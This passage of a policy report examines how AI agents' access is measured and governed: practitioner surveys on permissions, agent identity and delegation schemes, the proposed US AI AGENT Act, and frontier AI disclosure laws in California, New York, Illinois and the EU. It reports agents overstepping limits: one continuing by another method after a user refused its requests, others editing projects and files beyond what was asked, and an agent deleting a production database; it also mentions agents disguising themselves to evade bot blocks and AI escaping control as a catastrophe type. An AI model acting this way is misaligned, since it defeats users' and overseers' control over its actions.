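Kapner and colleagues measured whether rules exist and checked the rules' meaning in particular products against documentation, but did not measure their use in real deployments. They initially counted rules that allow any use of "find", a search command that can also delete files and start other programs. They withdrew 62 findings after learning from Claude Code's documentation that it does not automatically approve using "find" to delete files or start programs. A regulator who collected settings files without knowing how each version of each product interprets them would make the same mistake.

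### How practitioners decide

Settings don't show why people chose them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then ran a broader survey of 115 people, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The interviewees judged a request by its scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and whether the agent was working in a controlled environment.

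| Survey response | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| More willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More willing when the agent works in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Want lasting records or audit logs | 57.9% |
| Want finer controls over permissions or resources | 56.1% |
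| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Want more transparency about the agent's activity | 47.7% |
| Approve requests by default | 20.6% |

Several interviewees were surprised by what an agent did. One refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that method respected the refusals. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others. A third gave full permission and found extra files and an edited README, the file that introduces a project. In the last two cases the agent did more than the user had asked but stayed within its granted access, so a record of blocked or unauthorised actions would not have shown the problem.

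The survey's answers about limits describe what people intend to allow. A person who would never grant access to sensitive data can refuse only if the agent asks, and in auto mode Claude Code usually doesn't ask. Some of the 61.7% may already be running agents with the access they say they would never give. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active, which suggests that people can lose track of access they have granted.

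It is also uncertain how widely these views are held. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, and just over half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. Respondents chose from options drawn from the interviews, so the survey doesn't measure how many would have asked for finer controls unprompted. It also relies on self-reported habits. Of all 115 respondents, 73.0% believed they fully understood how their agents behave, yet 62.6% doubted that agents always did what they claimed.

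### What organisations report

Managers ought to know more than individual users about the agents across a company. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), an article on the trade site Help Net Security, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Its summary says that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off. But as Zorz paraphrases the question, respondents were asked only whether their organisation now lets AI make decisions and take actions that would have required human approval a year ago. A company that had automated the sorting of support tickets could truthfully answer yes while still requiring approval for everything important.

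In the survey, 49% of respondents said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, while 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems. The gap is more informative than either number because the same respondents answered both questions, so it shows how much their confidence depends on the wording. A regulator that asked companies only whether they had "visibility" would learn very little. Even the 49% figure reflects an untested belief, and a complete record of actions would show only the access an agent had used, not everything it could reach.

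About a quarter of respondents reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported that one had seen data it shouldn't have or started an unapproved action. These answers suggest that unintended access is common, though they don't show how serious the cases were. Only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI.

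Illumio probably sponsored the survey, since one of its vice-presidents supplies the commentary and advice in Zorz's article. The security company sells software for containing breaches, which addresses the problem the survey describes. This commercial interest is not a reason to dismiss the answers, but the 70% figure should not be used as an estimate of how many agents work unsupervised.

### The missing measurement

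The evidence is strongest for coding agents, particularly Claude Code. Many of its users have given it broad power to run code, and experienced users are more likely to let it work without approving each step. Developers increasingly download tools that can make changes as well as read data, and many applications don't ask for approval before a destructive tool call unless someone configures them to. Much less is known about agents that handle customer records, payments or email inside businesses, where the deployer chooses the tools and holds the logs.

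None of these sources measures effective access, which would require checking which systems and data the credentials of a known group of agents give access to on a given date. Anthropic can count calls and permission rules, but it can't tell what the account behind them can access. Tool listings contain no credentials, and surveys record what people believe. Nobody can therefore calculate how much of agents' access goes unused, or how many agents could delete a production database today. On the day before the deletion at PocketOS, its agent would have appeared in Anthropic's traffic as a coding agent making ordinary calls, and no survey answer or settings file would have included the token.

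## What would agent identity and registration schemes reveal?

A service can see which account a request came from, but often can't tell whether a person or an agent is using that account. Identity schemes would attach proof to each request of where it came from and, in the more ambitious designs, of who authorised it. Registration schemes would give a public body a list of agents or of the companies that provide them.

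Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a train ticket for no more than £80 by Friday. When the agent contacts the rail company's website, what the company can learn depends on the information sent with the request.

### A signed request

Programs that visit websites normally send a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the software. The sender can write anything there, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, warn that an attacker could copy the name of any AI system. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard with the number RFC 9421, gives the website a way to check who sent the request:

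1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
2. Before the agent sends a request, the company's software selects the parts to protect, such as the website's address and the type of request, and usually adds the time. It computes a signature from these parts with the private key.
3. The request travels with the signature and a note of which parts the signature covers and which key made it.
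4. The rail company looks up the public key and tests the signature against the request it received. The test fails if anyone has changed the protected parts or signed with a different key.

ChatGPT Agent signs its requests this way. If a request passes the test, the rail company knows that it came from OpenAI's product and whom to contact if something goes wrong, so it can let the agent past a filter that blocks bots. The company doesn't know which customer sent the agent or whether that customer wants a ticket. The signature also can't verify parts of the request that it doesn't cover, and someone who copies a signed request can send it again unless the website checks the time or refuses duplicates.

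A huge number of running agents can share one product's signature. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on decentralised identity, uses the term "partial identifier" for an attribute that several agents may share, such as a version tag or a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. A product-wide signature also doesn't distinguish one agent from another. If a malicious web page hijacks one user's agent, a website that receives only the signature must block every agent from that product or none.

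### Adding the user's authority

Signing a request is a form of authentication, which confirms who is calling. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from authorisation, which determines what the caller may do. The paper proposes that users issue their agents a delegation credential. A service could use the credential to verify that the caller is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the permissions the action needs.

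The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one service with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar. It uses one token for the user's identity, another for the agent's, and a third that links the two and specifies what the agent may do. The third token can expire, and the user can revoke it.

For the train ticket, the customer would sign in and approve a purchase of up to £80 before Friday. The agent would present the resulting credential to the rail company, which would check its signatures, confirm that the customer hadn't cancelled the permission and compare the price with the limit. If a hijacked agent asked for a £95 ticket, the company would refuse. South and colleagues contrast this with giving an agent a card number and telling it to keep to a budget, which works only if the agent behaves reliably.

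They also describe a doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent access to every record, including a specialist's video, but the agent can process only text. It therefore bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a routine caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had stated the agent's limits, the portal could have requested a human review.

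An agent may also pass authority to another agent, such as when the travel agent hands the payment to a second agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the sign-in protocol, would require services to check each transfer and ensure that no agent passes on more authority than it holds. The payment agent could then receive permission to pay the rail company without gaining access to the customer's calendar.

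Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, turns these ideas into checks for every consequential request. The service verifies the operator's signature, then checks whether the person's permission covers this exact action and is still valid. It also applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a new confirmation from the person before any irreversible action. If the request passes, the person gets a receipt and can challenge what the agent did. The service's own limits are especially valuable because they still work if someone has hijacked the agent or it carries no credential.

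| What arrives with the request | What the rail company learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A name in plain text | Which product the sender claims to be | Whether the claim is true |
| A valid signature | Which company's product sent the request | Which running agent it is and what its user wants |
| A verified identifier for one agent | Which of the product's many agents is calling | Whether the user authorised this purchase |
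| A delegation credential | Who authorised the purchase, for how much and until when | What else the agent can open |

A delegation credential describes the access granted for one purpose. The rail company has no need to see the agent's other credentials, which might include the password to the customer's work email. The identity provider, which issues the delegation credentials, would have a broader view because its records would list every still-valid permission it had issued. Those records could become the best inventory of granted access that an identity scheme produces. But they would omit any key pasted into a file and any account the agent reached through a browser where the user was already signed in.

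Delegation credentials also restrict little while services still accept ordinary tokens, as the company hosting PocketOS's data did.

### From proposals to standards

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, developed the idea of agent identity with various co-authors in three papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treated identifiers as one of three ways to see what agents are doing, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs.

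In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues then proposed giving an identifier to each instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user, because two sessions of the same product can behave very differently if an attacker hijacks one of them. They compared the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history. The ID would consist of a unique string and a set of attributes, such as test results, certifications or past incidents. It could also record which agent launched which. If an agent created many others to run an influence campaign, an investigator could follow the links back to the first.

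A service can rely on such an ID only if nobody has altered it on the way, the claimed author really wrote it, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the author is trustworthy. Existing cryptography can largely deal with the first three conditions. But a company's valid signature on a statement that an agent is safe proves only that the company made it.

Chan and colleagues define an attribute so broadly that an ID could list everything its agent can access, but none of their examples does. Security is a good reason to leave such a list out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), the third paper, notes that IDs could help attackers target particular agents and their users. If an ID listed an agent's credentials, an attacker could use it to judge whether the agent was worth attacking. The paper's main argument for IDs is that they allow action against the one agent causing harm, much as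 an operating system can stop a single program. It predicts that services dealing only with agents could require an ID, but that services also used by ordinary software would find this harder because ordinary programs have no IDs.

*AI Identity*, an April 2026 review, explains that OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from the user to an app. A deployer that applies OAuth unchanged to agents has two poor options. It can let the agent reuse the person's token, which makes the two indistinguishable to the service, or it can give the agent a broad, permanent key.

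The review describes several partial remedies. One protocol exchanges the user's token for one that shows the agent is acting for the user. Another lets a person approve a request later, on a different device. A vault can hold the real credentials and give the agent only references to them. But *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable chain of delegation. A relevant draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, was still at an early stage.

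Services can already check which company sent an agent, but they lack a common way to check whose authority it carries. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may become responsible for filling this gap. A Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would give NIST 180 days to identify open protocols for delegation that services can verify and users can revoke, or to write model standards if none are suitable. The bill names no existing protocol, evidently because its drafters considered none settled enough.

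### How many agents identify themselves

Few agents carried even the simpler kind of proof at the end of 2025. Among the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found:

| Practice | Products |
|---|---|
| Sign their web requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Publish a stable user-agent string and a range of network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Explicitly use browser-like names and home or local connections, so that their traffic resembles a person's | 6 |
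| Have no documented default for disclosing that they are AI | 21 |

The last figure covers disclosure to both users and outside services, and some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation shows. On business platforms, the customer who deploys the agent is generally responsible for telling people that they are dealing with AI.

A company that publishes an identity for its agents may not always use it. Staufer and colleagues report that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and the Comet browser agent, publishes names for its bots. They also report that the internet security company Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers using generic names to get around blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Another company, Browser Use, advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

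Signing has probably become more common since then, as Loosemore wrote in August 2026 that some agents running in the cloud now sign their traffic. But companies still have a reason not to sign, because websites can easily block an agent that identifies itself.

### Registration under the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The official record (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine published its analysis.

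The bill is primarily a competition measure. It aims to prevent a few major companies from dominating the market for agents, according to a one-page summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026). Users of large online platforms would gain the right to use an agent of their choice to shop, post or change settings. In return, the companies behind those agents would have to register and accept duties towards their users.

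Warner released the discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June, and the introduced bill has the same main components, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Under the draft, a provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents use a platform's interface for agents. The FTC may let providers register through self-attestation, vouching for their own compliance. The FTC or a recognised certification body must evaluate each registration within 180 days, but the draft does not specify whether an agent must wait for the result, so an agent could perhaps operate for months before anyone checked its provider's declarations.

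*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) refers to an FTC registry for trusted AI agents, but the draft legislation registers providers, so a company with ten million running agents would register once. The draft's definition of a provider includes a person who operates an agent for their own use. Someone running an open-source agent at home would have to register with the FTC before that agent could use a large platform's interface.

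A provider could also seek certification. The FTC may recognise independent bodies that publish standards and periodically assess whether agents meet them, and a certified provider would be presumed to comply with its duties. A certification body cannot get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform. This is a weak test of independence, since a body funded equally by five providers would pass.

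Under Senator Warner's draft, agents must keep real-time records of the actions they take for a user and show them to the user on request, except any the user has told them to delete. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, law professor Goodman (2026) argues that reliable records of what an agent did and why are not yet available. The objection is strong for records of why an agent acted, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be inaccurate. It is weaker for records of actions, which ordinary software can log and which are all the draft requires. These records can show which accounts an agent used, but may not reveal whether it favoured a particular seller.

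The FTC must also write rules for removing a provider that violates its duties or whose agent does. A platform may refuse an agent if its provider is unregistered, if it repeatedly facilitates fraud or if its user has withdrawn consent. Removing a provider would presumably cut off all its customers, including those whose agents had done nothing wrong.

Nothing in the draft would record what access an agent has. It does not specify what a registration must contain, so the FTC could in theory ask for this information when it writes the rules. The closest provision lets the FTC set an "authorized scope of delegated access" for agents in particular commercial settings. For example, it might decide that budgeting agents may read bank transactions but not make transfers. Such a limit would not show what any particular agent could actually do.

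| Information | Who would receive it under the draft |
|---|---|
| A provider's registration | The FTC or a certification body |
| An agent's actions | The user, on request |
| A platform's security standards for agents | The FTC, which publishes them |
| A platform's reasons for refusing an agent | The FTC and the provider; the public sees an edited version |
| Suspected breaches of a platform's standards | The FTC |
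| All the accounts and credentials an agent holds | No one |

The draft's scope is also narrow. It covers agents that deal with consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so it would leave out most agents that work inside companies, including the one at PocketOS. It also defines a covered agent as one that a user has authorised in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A provider whose agent has undocumented or unlimited access could therefore argue that the agent isn't covered, even though a register would most need to include such agents.

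According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Warner cited the Hugging Face intrusion when he presented the bill. But OpenAI's test agents were not acting for any consumer and did not enter through an interface meant for agents, so the registration duty would not have applied to them.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems and specifies what each entry must contain, which makes it a useful comparison. A provider gives its name and contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, a short description of the data the system uses and how it works, and instructions for use. Public authorities that deploy such a system must also register their use of it, but private companies that deploy one generally don't have to. Most entries are public, though those for policing and migration go into a restricted section.

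Whether an agent belongs in the database depends on its use. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the AI Act has no legal definition of "agent" and regulates AI systems by what they do. They classify agents that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk. A coding agent usually falls outside that category, even if it holds the key to a production database. The law identifies high-risk systems by how their decisions affect people, which can be a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do with its credentials.

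Nannini and colleagues note that a recruitment agent may connect to an applicant-tracking system, a calendar, email and an internal staff database. The provider's entry would describe the kinds of data the product uses. It would not show that one employer had connected the agent to a single mailbox while another had given it the records of 20,000 staff. If both employers were private companies, neither would appear in the registration database. The entry therefore resembles the product documentation that many developers already publish, with the advantage that the law requires the provider to supply it.

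The AI Act may still lead companies to compile better information than they register. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic compliance task is to compile an exhaustive inventory of its agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory would be much closer to a record of access than anything in the database, but it would stay in the provider's own files and might omit the connections that each customer chose.

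### Agents without a mark

All these schemes work best when an agent enters through a channel built for agents, but many agents don't. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that control a browser where the user is already signed in, or that reuse the cookies that keep the user signed in. Loosemore explains that a service may then receive the same account identity and device signals as it would from the user. Software that looks for unusual behaviour can sometimes detect automation, but it can't establish whether the user authorised it.

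Such an agent may be able to use every account open in the browser, which could include bank, work email and medical accounts. Some of the agents with the broadest effective access could therefore be the hardest to identify. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the AI AGENT Act contemplates a separate "door" for agents and does not address agents that control the user's browser. The draft also allows platforms to charge for heavy use of this door and to set security conditions. Users and providers have little reason to choose the door unless it works noticeably better than the browser.

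Loosemore and Chan and colleagues disagree about how a service should treat an agent that identifies itself as one but carries no proof. Loosemore's checklist gives "no entry" to any request without the operator's signature. Chan and colleagues recommend still giving access to agents without IDs, though a payment service might limit how many requests they can make. The more lenient approach seems better for most services at present, because an agent refused at the separate entrance for agents can often return through the user's browser, where the service has even less information about it. Refusal is easier to justify for large payments or changes to medical records, provided that the service applies the same limits to every request from an ordinary account. Loosemore recommends treating a valid login only as evidence that someone controls the account, since that person may not have performed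 the action.

### Privacy objections

People can now read a public web page without giving a name, but an agent that must always name its user would leave a record of who asked for the page. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents should generally identify themselves and the person they act for, except where that person could visit anonymously. In those cases, they say, the agent should be able to prove that someone has authorised it without revealing who. This is a good solution for reading a news site, but it matters less for the train ticket, because the rail company probably needs the customer's name anyway.

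Chan and colleagues also propose showing different parts of an ID to different parties. For example, a service might see the agent's certifications, while only a government authority could see the user's identity. They concede that anyone who learns the user's identity could pass it on, and that a data breach or legal investigation could expose information the company meant to keep private.

Even an identifier without a name could be used to track people. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, an investigator could follow a harmful agent from service to service, but companies could also combine their records of an innocent one. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate parts of a person's life, such as work and home. This would make it harder for companies to combine records, but also harder for an auditor to add up everything that one person's agents can reach.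 The designers of a public register of individual agents would have to resolve this conflict. A register of providers mostly avoids it because it contains so little about users, although the name of a person who runs an agent at home would presumably appear in the FTC's records.

### Competition objections

Identification also makes it easier for platforms to exclude agents that compete with their own. Pattison and colleagues describe platforms that ban automated access in their terms of service and developers that respond by disguising their agents. They read a preliminary ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity as a move towards requiring agents to have permission from both the user and the platform. Under that standard, an agent that identified itself honestly would give the platform the information it needed to refuse access.

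They propose duties for both sides. Agents would identify themselves, while platforms would disclose how they treat agents and restrict them only to address concrete risks such as fraud or overloaded servers, not to protect their own competitive position. The AI AGENT Act draft includes similar safeguards. A platform that turned an agent away on security grounds would have to explain why and give the provider time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days), and the provider could appeal to the FTC.

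Platforms also have legitimate concerns. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Agents also don't look at advertisements, which pay for many free services. Pattison and colleagues respond that users are already allowed to block advertisements and that agents could make small payments for content. The point about blocking is persuasive, but small payments depend on systems that publishers don't yet widely use. Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that requiring platforms to open an interface to outside agents could give attackers another way in. The draft partly addresses this by letting platforms set security standards, which the FTC would publish.

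Such rules may also be difficult to enforce. Goodman notes that the EU has struggled to make Meta and Apple comply with similar duties under its Digital Markets Act to open their systems. She also questions whether the FTC is independent enough to run a register, since the Supreme Court confirmed in 2026 that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies. If every agent needs the FTC's approval to reach the largest platforms, an administration could delay or remove a provider it disliked. Self-attestation would reduce this danger by giving officials less discretion over who may register, but it would leave the public with little more than each provider's assurance that its agents behave properly.

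## What do frontier AI laws make developers disclose?

Registration under the AI AGENT Act is still a proposal, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, to publish information about them. The laws aim to prevent catastrophes. None of them requires developers to disclose which systems a model can enter, though this would seem relevant because a model's access partly determines how much harm it can do.

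### Who California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

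Neither threshold depends on what a model is connected to. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cite outside estimates that only a few models had passed the computing threshold by October 2025 and that more would likely follow soon. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaving out such models is a serious omission for agents, because whoever hijacks an agent can use its credentials. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

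Most of the law concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or extortion, without meaningful human oversight
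- escape from the control of the developer or user.

An agent with too much access could plausibly cause a catastrophe of the second or third kind. But most agent accidents are far too small to count. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

### The framework and the transparency report

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

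As Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, the law requires a company to follow whatever it has published but doesn't prescribe standards or methods. If a developer promised to reassess its model before connecting it to payment systems, California could fine it for breaking that promise. This gives developers a reason not to make such promises.

The transparency report is about a particular model. All frontier developers must supply basic facts, and large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments:

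| Item in the report | Who must supply it | What it could reveal about agent access |
|---|---|---|
| Website, means of contact, release date and languages | All frontier developers | Nothing |
| Types of output | All frontier developers | Perhaps that the model can call tools, if the developer counts a tool call as a type of output |
| Intended uses | All frontier developers | That the developer expects people to use the model in agents |
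| General restrictions or conditions on use | All frontier developers | A ban on, for example, unsupervised financial transactions |
| Catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Large frontier developers | Which tools the model had during tests, if the summary includes them |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | Whether outsiders tested the model with tools |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Large frontier developers | Any safeguards on tools that the framework requires |

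No item mentions tools, credentials or permissions by name. A developer could list "software development" as an intended use and comply fully without saying whether the model will work in one folder or across a company's servers.

Of the required disclosures, risk assessments are the most promising source of information about agent permissions. To test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself, testers have to give it tools such as a terminal and a network connection, and a good summary would describe these. But customers may give the same model much more or much less access than it had in testing.

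A developer can also satisfy the duty by including the required items in a system card. The California Legislature found in the bill that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was inconsistent. SB 53 therefore mainly makes existing practice mandatory. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, lawmakers also removed requirements to disclose testing as they narrowed the bill from its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

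### Redactions and penalties

Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

These exceptions are reasonable, but they would probably cover much of what an outsider would want to know about access. Like agent IDs, a detailed list of access could help attackers, so a developer could easily justify removing it on security grounds. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone outside the company to check redactions before publication. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373*, a 2026 bill to amend the state's frontier AI law, would have an outside verifier check whether a developer's redactions comply with the rules.

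Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document or follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can bring the case. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of that revenue, and for the leading developers the share is far smaller. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

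### When a new report falls due

A developer must issue a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model in March as part of a shopping assistant that compares prices and suggests what to buy, and publishes its transparency report the same day. In June, without retraining the model, the developer connects the assistant to a payment service, which lets the assistant buy things with customers' saved cards. Does the developer have to publish a second report?

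1. The model isn't new, because customers have been using it since March.
2. It is probably not a substantially modified version either. The California Legislature left that phrase undefined and asked each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides. The nearest guidance is in the definition of a frontier model, which mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to a model. These are changes to the model itself, and the payment connection changes only the software around it.
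3. Unless the developer's own framework treats new tools as a substantial modification, no report falls due.

The assistant can now spend customers' money, but the public record hasn't changed since March. If the March report listed "no purchases" as a restriction, it is now wrong, and SB 53 probably wouldn't require a correction because its ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework.

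If the developer had instead fine-tuned the model to use the payment service better, it would have had a stronger reason to publish a new report, even though the assistant's access would be the same. Whether a new report is required depends on changes to the model, and an agent's access can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic probably didn't have to publish a report either when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which changed who approves the agent's actions. If a customer had connected the model to the payment service, the customer wouldn't have had to report anything, because it isn't a frontier developer.

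### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed a stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

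The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds as SB 53 and requires the same items in the transparency report, so the payment example would have the same result in New York. Fines are higher, at up to $3 million for each repeat violation, and the framework must describe the developer's methods "in detail".

New York also requires large frontier developers to file their business names, addresses, main owners and contacts every two years with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Like the federal register proposed in the AI AGENT Act, New York's register would identify companies without describing their agents.

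The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Even without a new law, it might be able to use this power to ask developers which tools they supply with their models. It probably couldn't ask a business that only deploys an agent, because the act imposes its duties on frontier developers.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The Act repeats California's thresholds and report items, but also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. It is the first law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. It gives no later date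 for the transparency report, so that duty seems to start in 2027.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may learn more about the developer's safeguards than the government does. But the audit covers compliance with the law and the developer's framework, so if neither sets requirements for tools or credentials, the auditor has no standard to judge them by.

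Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. If so, that standard will not require any of the country's largest developers to describe what their agents can access.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act comes closer. Nannini and colleagues explain that it regulates AI models separately from the agents built on them. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the EU rules cover more models.

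Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, and for companies that build on their models. Where relevant, the documentation for these companies must explain how the model can interact with outside software. This is useful to companies that want to turn a model into an agent, but the public doesn't receive it. The main document that providers must publish is a summary of their training data.

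A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. Under the Code, a change such as access to additional tools could require an updated report if it seriously weakens the provider's case that the risks are acceptable. In the payment example, a signatory would have to consider whether the new connection weakened its case that much, and could reasonably decide that small purchases with a customer's own card did not. The public would see at most a summary of the report.

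These rules do not fit agents well. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or autonomous tool use. The high-risk category depends on an agent's purpose, so an accounting agent does not fall into it just because it reads invoices and triggers payments.

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The rules for most high-risk systems were also due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in its Digital Omnibus package. The postponement would affect agents used in hiring or lending, but would change little about what developers report about their models.

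| Law and status in December 2026 | Who is covered | What they disclose | To whom | Does the public see it? | Are access or tools mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: in force | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Framework; transparency report for each new model | The public, on the developer's website | Yes, with redactions | No |
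| New York's RAISE Act: amended, starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a company filing | The public; Department of Financial Services | Yes, with redactions; also a list of companies that have filed | No, though the office may add reporting duties |
| Illinois's law: starts 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus a company filing and an annual audit | The public; the state emergency management agency; the attorney general | Yes, with redactions; also a list of companies that have filed | No |
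| EU AI Act: model rules in force | Providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation; summary of training data | AI Office; companies that build on the model | Only the training summary | Yes, as interaction with outside software |
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary | Providers that sign it | For models with systemic risk, a safety framework and model reports | AI Office | Summaries, where needed | Yes, new tools can be a reason to update a report |

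The table leaves out incident reports and the confidential summaries about internal use that all three state laws require.

### Why agent builders and deployers fall outside

Under the state laws, a frontier developer is a company that has used, or plans to use, the required computing power to train a model. A company that builds agents on someone else's model doesn't qualify, and neither does a business that uses those agents. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* confirms that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic is the only one of the three companies that these laws were clearly written for, and the stray token would not have changed its transparency report.

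Lawmakers chose this scope mainly to avoid burdening smaller companies. The California Legislature wanted to learn about the most serious risks without burdening companies behind the frontier. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) gives a similar reason for a federal draft that would concentrate transparency reporting on frontier developers and exempt startups, open-source developers and organisations with fewer resources. A dozen or so large developers can afford safety staff and lawyers, and a small state office can read what they publish. If every business with an agent had to file a framework, the office would receive far more documents than it could use, most of them about agents doing low-risk tasks such as sorting email.

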